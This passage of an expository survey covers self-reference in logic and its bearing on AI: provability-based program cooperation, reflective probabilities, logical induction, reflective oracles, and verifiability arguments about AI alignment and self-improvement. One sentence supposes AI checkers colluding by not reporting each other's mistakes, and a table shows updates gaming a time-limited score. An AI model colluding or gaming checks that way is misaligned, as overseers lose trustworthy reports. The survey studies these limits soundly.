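| It can write k with about log k symbols. | This holds because S uses binary numerals. |
| It can use abbreviations. | The proof doesn't need them. |
| If a proof has n symbols, the theory can verify it with a proof whose length is proportional to n. | The length is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16. |

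A polynomial bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs that are very short compared with k. The proof assistant Lean has checked all of this. The full formalisation has about 159,000 lines, 96,000 of them for the bound in the last row. AI models wrote most of the code, but Lean's kernel checks every proof, so readers mainly need to check the ten definitions the results depend on.

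The theorem doesn't specify how large k has to be. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak theory and two specific programs, and finding the smallest k at which the programs cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues also settled a match that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open. CupodBot(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns DupocBot into CupodBot. The axioms of S treat the two actions symmetrically, so the same swap turns any proof in S into another proof of the same length. The two programs therefore play opposite actions against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

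Some matches remain undecided because they depend on proving that a search fails. A search limited to k symbols is finite, so if it fails, S can prove that it does, but the proof may need more than k symbols. For example, a program could cooperate if it finds a proof in S, at most k symbols long, that it defects, and defect otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. The program therefore defects, but any proof of this in S must have more than k symbols, because the search would have found a shorter one.

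Duclaux and colleagues decide 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on whether particular short proofs exist, and finding such proofs would also answer an open question about a bounded form of the second incompleteness theorem. For every n, S proves the sentence "no proof with at most n symbols leads to a contradiction". Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of its shortest proof grows at least as fast as some positive power of n, but nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough.

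Their paper also considers programs that have only partial information about each other. In simulations with eight programs, more information made cooperation easier to sustain. For programs that cooperated only if they assigned at least 80% probability to facing a suitable opponent, full cooperation became possible when the information removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but not when it removed 47%.

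Cooperation between programs isn't always desirable. Duclaux and colleagues consider AI systems that check each other's work. If these systems can predict each other well enough to cooperate, they can also agree not to report each other's mistakes.

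## Agents that assign probabilities to sentences about themselves

Tarski's theorem prevents a language from containing a predicate that picks out exactly its own true sentences, and the Löbian obstacle stops an agent from proving that whatever its successor proves is true. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked whether degrees of belief avoid these limits. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A language can contain a symbol for the probabilities that an agent assigns to that language's sentences, and the agent's beliefs about these probabilities can be correct up to an arbitrarily small error.

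### Probabilities over sentences

Let T be a consistent theory that contains PA, in a language with an extra symbol P, and suppose T has no axioms about P. An assignment of probabilities to the sentences of this language is *coherent* if we can get it by spreading a total weight of 1 over the models of T and taking P(φ) to be the weight of the models in which φ is true. Every theorem of T then has probability 1, every sentence that T refutes has probability 0, and P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all sentences φ and ψ.

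*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why an assignment with these properties is always coherent. (Readers of the post noticed that equivalent sentences must also have the same probability.) We go through all the sentences in order and add each one or its negation to T at random, using its probability given the earlier choices. The result is a complete and consistent theory, so it has a model, and φ is true in that model with probability P(φ).

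The symbol P is supposed to stand for the agent's own assignment. P(φ) is the probability the agent actually assigns to φ, while P(⌜φ⌝) is a term of the language, and the agent can have beliefs about its value. Christiano and colleagues require the following for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

**If a < P(φ) < b, then the agent assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b".**

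For example, an agent that assigns probability 0.9 to Goldbach's conjecture is certain that its probability for the conjecture lies between 0.89 and 0.91, between 0.899 and 0.901, and so on. But this reflection principle doesn't require the agent to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.9.

### "My probability is less than 1"

By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence U for which T proves U ↔ P(⌜U⌝) < 1.

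1. Suppose that P(U) is less than 1. It then lies between −1 and 1, so by the reflection principle the agent is certain that P(⌜U⌝) lies between −1 and 1.
2. This implies U, so the agent is certain of U, and P(U) is 1 after all.

P(U) must therefore be 1. This makes U false if the symbol P stands for the agent's actual probabilities, so the agent is certain of a false sentence about itself. But there is no contradiction, because the agent doesn't know that P(U) is exactly 1. By the reflection principle, it is certain that P(⌜U⌝) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. Since it is certain of U, it is also certain that P(⌜U⌝) is below 1. These claims can all be true in a nonstandard model, where P(⌜U⌝) can be 1 − 1/c for a nonstandard number c.

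The full converse of the reflection principle would lead to a contradiction. The agent is certain that P(⌜U⌝) is below 1, so the converse would imply that P(U) is below 1, but P(U) is 1. A weaker converse holds: if the agent gives any positive probability to "a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b", then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

The sentence "My probability is less than 1/2" must have probability 1/2. If its probability were lower, the agent would be certain that it was lower, and therefore certain of the sentence. If it were higher, the agent would be certain that the sentence is false. At exactly 1/2, the agent is certain that the probability is within any given positive distance of 1/2, but undecided whether the probability is slightly below 1/2. "My probability is greater than 0" is more like the truth-teller, since some assignments give it probability 0 and others 1.

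### Why such an assignment exists

We can't build P sentence by sentence, because its values depend on facts about P itself. Christiano and colleagues prove that it exists by looking for a fixed point:

1. Take any coherent assignment Q, and list all the true statements of the form "Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b". Let f(Q) be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to everything on the list, with the symbol P in place of Q.
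2. f(Q) isn't empty. Take a model of T in which P stands for Q, and give probability 1 to the sentences that are true in it and 0 to the others.
3. Any weighted average of two assignments in f(Q) is also in f(Q).
4. Suppose that the assignments Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on approach Q, that each Pₙ is in f(Qₙ), and that P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on approach some P. Then P is in f(Q). If Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Qₙ(φ) from some point on. From there, every Pₙ gives probability 1 to "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b", and so does the limit.
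5. By a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, these conditions imply that some P is in f(P). This P gives probability 1 to every such statement about itself.

We can graph this for the sentence "My probability is less than 1/2". If Q gives it a probability below 1/2, every assignment in f(Q) gives it 1, and if Q gives it more than 1/2, they all give it 0. If Q gives it exactly 1/2, the list contains only intervals around 1/2, which leave open whether the sentence is true, so the assignments in f(Q) can give it any probability from 0 to 1. The graph therefore has a vertical line at 1/2, and this crosses the line where input and output are equal. Without the vertical line, the graph would jump from 1 to 0 and never cross the line of equality, which is the liar's problem.

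Step 4 needs the error that the reflection principle allows. Q(φ) can be exactly 1/2 even if Qₙ(φ) never is, so the step would fail if the list contained exact values.

Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges that the proof doesn't provide a way to compute P. The theorem also doesn't show how to define P in the original language, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of the post. Like the predicate True in CT, P is a new symbol that the original language doesn't define, so the result doesn't contradict Tarski's theorem. P must take values other than 0 and 1, because "My probability is less than 1/2" must have probability 1/2. The theorem therefore isn't trivial in the way the same reader suggested it might be.

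### What the agent gets wrong about itself

The agent satisfies the reflection principle but can't be certain that it does. If it were certain of this and of its own coherence, it could follow the argument about U and become certain that P(⌜U⌝) is exactly 1. This is equivalent to ¬U, so the agent would be certain of both U and ¬U, which is incoherent.

The agent must also be certain that the numbers are nonstandard. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent assignment satisfying the reflection principle gives a total weight of 0 to models with only the ordinary numbers. The agent is certain of "0.9 < P(⌜U⌝) < 1", "0.99 < P(⌜U⌝) < 1" and so on. Because its probabilities come from weights over models, it must also be certain that all of these sentences are true together. They can't all be true in a model with only the ordinary numbers,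 because no number below 1 in such a model is greater than all of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on.

The post also describes how to avoid this problem by requiring weights to add up only for finitely many sets of models at a time. All the weight can then be on standard models. Under this rule, we could choose a natural number at random so that each number has probability 0. The chosen number would be certain to exceed 10, 100, and so on, but it would still be an ordinary number.

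The procrastination problem also returns. Suppose all the agents in an endless sequence use the same P, and agent n presses a button exactly when it assigns a probability below 1 to Lₙ, the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button".

1. Suppose that P(Lₙ) is below 1. Lₙ₊₁ implies Lₙ, so P(Lₙ₊₁) is also below 1.
2. By the reflection principle, P gives probability 1 to "P(⌜Lₙ₊₁⌝) is below 1", and therefore to "agent n + 1 presses the button".
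3. This implies Lₙ, so P(Lₙ) is 1, which contradicts the supposition.

Every agent is therefore certain that a later agent will press the button, and no agent presses it. The same thing happened with the agents that trusted each other's proofs.

### When introspection becomes an axiom

Philosophers who study rational belief often assume that people can know their own degrees of belief. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, test such assumptions in a formal theory. "Typefree" means that the theory assigns probabilities to sentences that themselves mention probability. Their basic theory, RKf, contains the usual laws of probability for finite combinations of sentences and a rule that whatever we can prove in the theory has probability 1. Most of the principles they try to add lead to a contradiction:

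| New axiom | Result |
|---|---|
| If an agent is certain of φ, it is certain that it is certain of φ. | inconsistent |
| If an agent isn't certain of φ, it is certain that it isn't. | inconsistent |
| If an agent is certain that it isn't certain of φ, then it isn't. | inconsistent |
| If an agent is certain that it is certain of φ, then it is. | consistent |
| Given that its probability for φ is a, an agent's probability for φ is a. | inconsistent |
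| Whatever this theory proves has probability 1. | inconsistent |

The proof for the first row uses U again:

1. Suppose the agent is certain of U. By the new axiom, it is certain that it is certain of U. But "the agent is certain of U" is equivalent to ¬U, so it is also certain of ¬U, which is impossible.
2. So the agent isn't certain of U. This is what U states, so we have proved U.
3. By the rule, U has probability 1, which contradicts step 2.

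Step 3 applies the rule to something we derived from the new axiom. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that the principle could still be true of some agents, as long as it isn't an axiom. The 2013 result relies on the same distinction, because the agent satisfies the reflection principle without being certain of it.

The fifth row is surprising because the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called its principle "I should think, uncontroversial". He also proposed a version about the future: given that an agent will later assign probability a to φ, it should assign probability a to φ now. Critics of this version imagine a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who expects to take it shouldn't treat their future confidence as evidence. Cieśliński and colleagues add an objection that doesn't require irrationality. If the agent learns nothing in the meantime and keeps the same probabilities,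 the principle about the future becomes the one in the fifth row.

The last row follows from the second incompleteness theorem. If the theory proves that all its theorems have probability 1, then it proves that 0 = 1 has probability 1 if 0 = 1 is a theorem. It also proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0, so it proves that 0 = 1 isn't a theorem, and therefore that the theory is consistent.

One way to keep introspection is to adapt Kripke's construction from truth to probability, as Campbell-Moore does in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*. Some sentences then have only a range of probabilities, such as 0 to 1. Introspection is consistent if we express it with a truth predicate, so that the agent is certain that it is *true* that its probability is a. The drawback, as with Kripke's theory of truth, is that some questions about the agent's probabilities have no definite answer.

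### A condition that turns probability into truth

RKf has no law for infinite combinations, but Cieśliński and colleagues also consider a stronger theory that has one. In this theory, the probability of "some number satisfies φ" is the limit of the probabilities of "one of the numbers from 0 to n satisfies φ" as n increases. Like FS, the theory is consistent but ω-inconsistent. Cieśliński and colleagues consider ω-inconsistency almost as bad as a contradiction and recommend RKf instead.

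Logicians call this law the *Gaifman condition*, after Haim Gaifman. It seems natural. "All swans are white" means that the first swan is white, the second swan is white, and so on, so its probability should be the limit of the probability that the first n swans are white. But Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that it leaves no room for uncertainty about arithmetic. **A coherent assignment over PA that satisfies the Gaifman condition gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.**

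1. PA proves every true Δ0 sentence and refutes every false one, so these have probability 1 and 0.
2. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, then for every n, "the conjecture holds up to n" has probability 1. By the Gaifman condition, the conjecture has probability 1 too. If it is false, PA refutes it, so it has probability 0. The same goes for every Π1 sentence, and hence for every Σ1 sentence.
3. The twin prime conjecture has the instances "there are twin primes above 0", "there are twin primes above 1" and so on. These are Σ1 sentences, so by step 2 each has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The limit then gives the conjecture the right value. We can continue in this way through all levels of the arithmetical hierarchy.

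By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines such an assignment, so no algorithm can compute it.

The 2013 assignment avoids this result because it violates the Gaifman condition. For every n, it gives probability 1 to "P(⌜U⌝) is greater than 1 − 1/n". But it gives probability 0 to "for every n, P(⌜U⌝) is greater than 1 − 1/n", which is equivalent to ¬U.

Mercier and colleagues take their question from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wanted a logic of inductive reasoning with a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a learning machine could use. Earlier work by Gaifman and Marc Snir assumed that the numbers are always the ordinary natural numbers, which already implies the Gaifman condition. Gaifman and Snir knew that their probabilities weren't definable over the whole language, so they required definability only for simple combinations of empirical statements.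 Mercier and colleagues object that this restriction excludes the arithmetical sentences that made the language rich.

If we drop the Gaifman condition and require only coherence, some assignments have arithmetical definitions. For example, we can give probability 1 to the sentences true in the model of PA that Henkin's construction produces, and 0 to the others. To get probabilities in between, we can start the construction from several assumptions about the empirical world and take a weighted average of the resulting assignments.

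An algorithm can approximate such an assignment by a series of guesses that eventually converges, but we can never tell how close the current guess is. Mercier and colleagues argue that this makes the assignment useless in practice. They also prove that we can't do better, because **no coherent assignment over PA is computable**. Suppose an algorithm could compute the probabilities to any desired accuracy. For each sentence φ, we could compute the probabilities of φ and ¬φ, each together with the earlier choices, more and more accurately until one was clearly above 0, and then choose that one. These choices would form a complete and consistent extension of PA that an algorithm can recognise, which contradicts the first incompleteness theorem.

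The 2013 assignment is coherent over a theory that contains PA, so it isn't computable either. A computable agent has to assign some theorems a probability other than 1, at least until it has had time to prove them. Mercier and colleagues leave open how to define a computable assignment that learns logical facts sensibly.

### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, solves a version of this problem by letting the probabilities change over time. Before that, MIRI had sought probabilities that respect the logical relations between sentences and also fit observed patterns. For example, an agent that can't calculate the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π should assign a probability of about 10% to that digit being 7. According to MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, its researchers had achieved each property separately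 but found it difficult to get both at once.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats probabilities as prices on a stock market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. If the reasoner's probability for φ on day n is 50%, anyone can buy or sell shares in φ for 50 cents that day. A separate program keeps publishing theorems of a theory such as PA.

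A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. "Possible" here means compatible with the theorems published so far. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can exploit the market. For example, if the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed well above 10 cents, a trader could keep making money by selling these shares.

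Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm sets the prices by simulating a growing number of traders. Each day, it looks for prices at which their combined trades can't make a significant profit. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the traders' orders have to change continuously with the price, so a trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, for example.

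This continuity also deals with self-reference. Let Vₙ be the sentence "the price of Vₙ on day n is below 50 cents". As n increases, the price of Vₙ on day n approaches 50 cents. If it stayed well below, traders could profit by buying, and if it stayed well above, they could profit by selling. Very close to 50 cents, their orders can't change sharply enough to depend on which side the price is on. The market also prices sentences about its other prices with limited precision. For large n, if the price of a sentence on day n is comfortably within some interval, the price of "it is within this interval" is close to $1 on the same day.

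If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof in PA with at most f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction" approaches $1. The market can therefore assign a high probability to the absence of contradictions even among proofs far too long to examine. But if the published theorems are those of PA, the price of Con(PA) itself approaches a value strictly between $0 and $1, because PA neither proves nor refutes it.

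The price of Con(PA) can't approach 0, because a trader could then exploit the market by buying one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 but would own more and more shares that could each still pay $1. The same strategy with shares in ¬Con(PA) shows that the price of Con(PA) can't approach $1. The market therefore violates the Gaifman condition, because it becomes certain of each instance "n doesn't code a proof of a contradiction" but not of the general statement.

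Logical inductors also learn to trust their later prices. Conditional on the price of φ being above p on some later day, today's price for φ is roughly at least p. This is an approximate form of van Fraassen's reflection principle, and it avoids the contradiction because it allows small errors. It resembles the trust that an agent relying on proofs can't have because of the Löbian obstacle. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, so it doesn't ensure that the prices are reliable on any particular day.

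The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. It has to simulate the traders, check their possible losses under many combinations of truth values, and search for suitable prices by brute force. There is also no general method for calculating how many days it takes the prices to reach a given accuracy. Over time, the prices converge to a coherent assignment over PA, so such a method would let us compute that assignment, which Mercier and colleagues proved is impossible.

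### Oracles that answer questions about their users

Christiano's probabilistic logic also led to *reflective oracles*, which Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano presented in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can query for answers it couldn't compute itself. One classical oracle determines whether any ordinary program ever stops. It can't do this for programs that query the oracle, because such a program could query it about itself and then do the opposite of the answer.

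A reflective oracle does answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. The programs can flip coins, and each question has the form "Does program M return 1 with a probability above p?" The rules are:

- If M returns 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M returns 0 with a probability above 1 − p, the oracle answers no.
- In all other cases, the oracle can give either answer or choose at random.

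A program can ask the oracle whether its own probability of returning 1 is above 1/2, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the program returned 1 with probability above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes, and the program would always return 0. If it returned 0 with probability above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no, and the program would always return 1. The oracle must therefore answer yes with probability exactly 1/2. A fixed-point argument like the one for P shows that some oracle can satisfy the rules for all programs at once.

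Agents can use such an oracle to predict each other. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and Alice wins if the choices match while Bob wins if they differ. Alice asks the oracle whether Bob is more likely than not to choose heads, and chooses heads if the answer is yes. Bob asks the same about Alice, but chooses tails if the answer is yes. If Bob were more likely to choose heads, Alice would always choose heads, so Bob would always choose tails. A similar contradiction would follow if Bob were more likely to choose tails. So Bob and Alice each choose heads with probability 1/2.

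This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. More generally, agents that use a reflective oracle to choose their best responses play a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents therefore defect, whereas two FairBots cooperate.

Reflective oracles don't solve the procrastination problem. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers a sequence of agents that each leave pressing the button to their successors if the oracle predicts that one of them will press it. The prediction concerns a program that checks the later agents one by one and returns 1 when it finds one who presses the button. If nobody does, this program runs forever and returns nothing, so the oracle's rules allow any answer. The oracle can therefore predict with probability 1 that someone will press the button, which leads every agent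 to leave it unpressed.

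## What the theorems do and do not show about minds and AI systems

The incompleteness theorems apply to any set of sentences that is consistent, includes enough arithmetic, contains everything that follows from its members, and can be listed by an algorithm. People have used the theorems to argue that human minds aren't machines, that AI systems face permanent limits, and that God exists. These arguments usually go wrong because the mind or system doesn't meet the conditions, or because the conclusion is stronger than what the theorems prove.

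### Lucas and Penrose

In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed that Gödel's theorem proves "that minds cannot be explained as machines". The physicist Roger Penrose made similar claims in 1989 and 1994. The core of the argument is:

1. Suppose that a mathematician's mind is a machine. Then an algorithm lists all the arithmetical sentences she can prove.
2. The list is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, so its Gödel sentence G isn't on it.
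3. But she can see that G is true.
4. So she can prove a sentence that isn't on the list of everything she can prove, which is a contradiction.

The standard reply, which goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1960, rejects step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the listed sentences are consistent. A machine whose theory contains PA proves this conditional too, so the mathematician hasn't yet seen anything the machine can't prove. To establish G itself, she would have to establish that the listed sentences are consistent.

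A person may be able to recognise that a familiar theory such as PA is consistent, but a machine that uses ZFC can also prove this. Lucas's argument requires her to recognise consistency in every case, including that of the machine that describes her own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this highly implausible and reports a wide consensus that the argument fails. Even experts misjudge consistency. In 1932, Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness theorems wouldn't apply to his new system of logic, but Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser later proved that system inconsistent.

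Step 2 is also doubtful. Real mathematicians make mistakes and contradict themselves, so their assertions don't form a consistent theory. The argument therefore has to be about an idealised mathematician who never errs.

Paul Benacerraf drew a more modest conclusion in 1967, that a mathematician may be a machine but unable to find out which one. Suppose she could prove that a particular algorithm lists exactly what she can prove, and also that everything she can prove is true. She could then prove the algorithm's Gödel sentence, which isn't on its list, so she can't prove both claims. This limitation is no evidence that she isn't a machine, because PA can't prove its own soundness either, and an algorithm lists PA's theorems.

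### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture that was not published until 1995. He argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the power of any finite machine", or there are Diophantine problems that no human could ever solve. Diophantine problems concern whole-number solutions of polynomial equations, and Gödel knew how to turn his undecided sentences into such problems.

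Suppose that all the arithmetical sentences humans could ever prove are true. If no algorithm lists these sentences, the mind surpasses every machine. If some algorithm does, the first incompleteness theorem gives a sentence that humans can neither prove nor refute.

Gödel called it a "mathematically established fact" that either the human mind surpasses every machine or some mathematical problems are beyond us, but he recognised that his theorems don't settle which is true. He believed that the mind surpasses every machine, because he thought human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could never answer. This is a philosophical conviction, and someone who doesn't share it can accept that some problems are beyond us.

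The disjunction also depends on what "could ever prove" means. Actual humans will write down only finitely many proofs, and an algorithm can list any finite set. The argument must therefore be about idealised people who have unlimited time and memory and make no mistakes, and it isn't clear that there is a definite set of sentences such people could prove.

### A language model's outputs are not a theory

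The incompleteness theorems don't apply to the outputs of a language model as such. A trained model is a program, so an algorithm can list everything it could output. But the model may assert a sentence in response to one prompt and deny it in response to another, and its outputs need not include everything that follows from them. If we added all the consequences of contradictory outputs, we would get every sentence.

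The incompleteness theorems apply to a formal theory in which an AI model writes proofs. If we accept the model's answers only when the proof assistant Lean has checked them, the model can't prove the Gödel sentence of Lean's logic, assuming that logic is consistent. A human restricted to Lean faces the same limit.

In the preprint *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, Majumdar (2026) assumes that every model contains a consistent theory and considers a sequence of ever larger systems. The nth system reasons with a theory Tₙ that includes the earlier theories. By Rosser's theorem, each Tₙ leaves some sentence ρₙ undecided. Majumdar concludes that the nth system can't solve ρₙ.

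The paper's conclusion doesn't follow, because the system may solve a sentence that Tₙ doesn't decide. The paper defines the sentences that Tₙ decides as only part of the tasks the system solves, so the system could answer other sentences correctly by using a stronger theory or by guessing. If "solving" a sentence has to mean deciding it in Tₙ, the conclusion is correct but only restates Rosser's theorem. The paper also doesn't show that a trained network contains such a theory.

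The sentence ρₙ that Tₙ leaves undecided can be an axiom of Tₙ₊₁, so the undecided sentence can be different for each theory. If an algorithm generates the whole sequence of theories, some sentence stays undecided throughout, as with repeatedly adding Gödel sentences. But if people choose new axioms as they go, Rosser's theorem doesn't rule out that every sentence eventually has a proof or a refutation.

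Majumdar's other main result is that the gains from expansion must shrink towards zero. If each system can do everything that the previous ones could, the share of tasks solved never falls, and that share can't exceed 100%. The result is correct, but we can learn little from it about real progress, because the systems could solve nothing for a thousand steps and then 90% of all tasks at the next.

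Tarski's theorem implies one limit that doesn't depend on consistency. No algorithm can decide which arithmetical sentences are true, so any program that answers "true" or "false" to every arithmetical sentence gets some of them wrong. However, a network with a fixed maximum input length accepts only finitely many sentences. A table of correct answers exists for these, even if nobody knows how to find it.

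### Rice's theorem

Many arguments about AI safety rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, such as "outputs 1 on input 0", and not of how its code looks, such as "has fewer than 100 lines". **If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.**

Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program outputs 1 on input 0. For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M and then outputs 1. The new program outputs 1 on input 0 exactly when M stops, so we could use the checker to decide whether M stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every M. A similar construction works for the other properties.

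Rice's theorem doesn't imply that any particular program is impossible to verify. A program that consists of the single instruction "output 1" obviously outputs 1. There are individual programs whose behavior can't be proved in a given theory, such as the 215-state machine in ZFC, but showing this took a separate argument.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply this distinction to neural networks in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). They suppose that a program, the judge, decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the judge would approve all of its outputs.

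But an ordinary feed-forward network performs a fixed number of operations and always stops. If its input has L bits, we can in principle test all 2ᴸ possible inputs, so the question is decidable. In practice the test is infeasible even for 300-bit inputs, since there are more than 10⁹⁰ of them.

Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding method: run the judge on each output and replace any output it rejects with a default that it accepts. This guarantees that the judge accepts everything the combined system produces. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing a judge that captures what we want.

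### Checking a system that changes itself

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, a preprint, study a program that they call a gate. Given the current program p and a proposed replacement q, the gate must always stop and either accept or reject q. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate accepts all improvements and nothing else:

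1. Let p be a program that outputs 0.
2. Let q be a program that runs the gate on p and q, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if it rejects q. Kleene's recursion theorem, the counterpart of the diagonal lemma for programs, lets q refer to its own code.
3. If the gate accepts q, then q is no better than p. If the gate rejects q, then q is an improvement.

This result applies to every kind of checker, while the Löbian obstacle limits what an agent can prove about its successor. Asking only for one improvement from a list that contains some doesn't help, because the list can consist of copies of p and a program that outputs 1 only if the search doesn't choose it. Random choices don't help either. If a gate always stops and has an error rate of at most one third, we can get a gate without errors by simulating all its possible coin flips and following the majority. Keeping the gate's code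 secret makes q harder to find, but q still exists.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are classical and that their result about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Lean has checked their three main theorems. They stress that the results don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted settings.

A gate that rejects every update never accepts a bad one. The same is true of a gate that accepts an update only with a proof that it is an improvement, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, provided the proof system is sound. But the proof-based gate still rejects infinitely many good updates. Proving that an update from p to q is an improvement requires proving that p doesn't output 1, which may be true because p runs forever. No sound proof system proves every true statement of this kind.

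The impossibility theorem no longer holds if programs have a time limit and the gate only has to consider a fixed number of proposals, because the gate can then run each proposal up to the limit. The program q is no longer an obstacle, since running the gate takes longer than the time limit allows. Real systems for improving AI models have such limits, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

But the gate now measures success within the time limit, which isn't the same as success. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates in which each program does better by the first measure and worse by the second. With four tasks, it looks like this:

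| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Score with time limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| After one update | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| After two updates | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

This requires no self-reference and no attempt to fool the gate. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. This example matters more in practice than the impossibility theorem because it could happen in a system that people actually build.

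Moser and colleagues exempt gates that consult a person, on the grounds that these aren't computable procedures. This assumes something close to what Lucas tried to prove. If human judgements are computable and the gates always reach a decision, the theorem covers them too.

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws the much stronger conclusion that an algorithm can certify that a system will remain safe only if the system has stopped changing what it does. The paper considers a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version. Under certain assumptions, the paper correctly derives from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe.

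The paper's own example refutes its next inference, that no algorithm can decide whether a program *that we know is safe* will remain safe. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule removes all its answers except the one for input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is correct for all of them. The original question is undecidable only because it is hard to tell which programs are safe initially.

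The theorem also assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, so it does not apply to rules designed to preserve safety. For example, a system could keep rewriting everything forever except a final filter that blocks all numbers above 100, and we could still prove that it will never output a number above 100.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding it, so a simple program can check a far more capable one that supplies proofs of its claims. HOL Light's small kernel, for example, can check proofs it could never have found. This counts against Gumbau Mezquita's further argument that only a general AI could supervise another one, so that each supervisor would need its own.

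Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, also a preprint, are more careful about applying a theorem to machines. They use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code, and argue that lasting self-improvement may require a similar ability. They find no evidence that current language models fully have this ability, but they base this assessment on how the models are built, not on the theorem alone.

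### Checking one's own interpretation of rules

Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, asks how hard it is for an AI system to verify that it has understood its instructions. The paper appeared in the peer-reviewed proceedings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. Young models instructions as a list of terms, each with two possible meanings, and constraints on which meanings can go together. The problem is to decide whether some choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints.

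In Young's example, the terms are "helpful", "honest" and "privacy". "Helpful" can mean giving users what they request or serving their best interests. "Honest" can mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. There are two constraints:

- If "helpful" means giving users what they request, "privacy" can't mean not recording conversations.
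- If "honest" means correcting misconceptions, "helpful" must mean serving users' best interests.

Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints.

Young proves that the general problem is NP-complete. This means we can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into this form. 3-SAT asks whether a list of statements such as "x or not y or z" can all be true at once. Each variable becomes a term, and each statement becomes a constraint.

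The proof doesn't depend on self-reference in the way Gödel's does. Young adds a sentence stating that its own terms have a consistent interpretation, but deciding whether that sentence is true is the same as the original problem. The result is about finding a consistent interpretation, and a system that has already chosen one can check the constraints quickly. The model doesn't address whether the chosen meanings are the ones intended by the people who wrote the rules.

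NP-completeness doesn't support Young's inference that a system that responds quickly to complex rules can't have checked them completely. It describes how the difficulty grows in the worst case, not how long any particular set of rules takes. A computer can go through the eight combinations in the example almost instantly. Each constraint in the example also involves only two terms, and fast methods exist for problems of that kind, however many terms there are in total. The hardness proof needs constraints that involve three.

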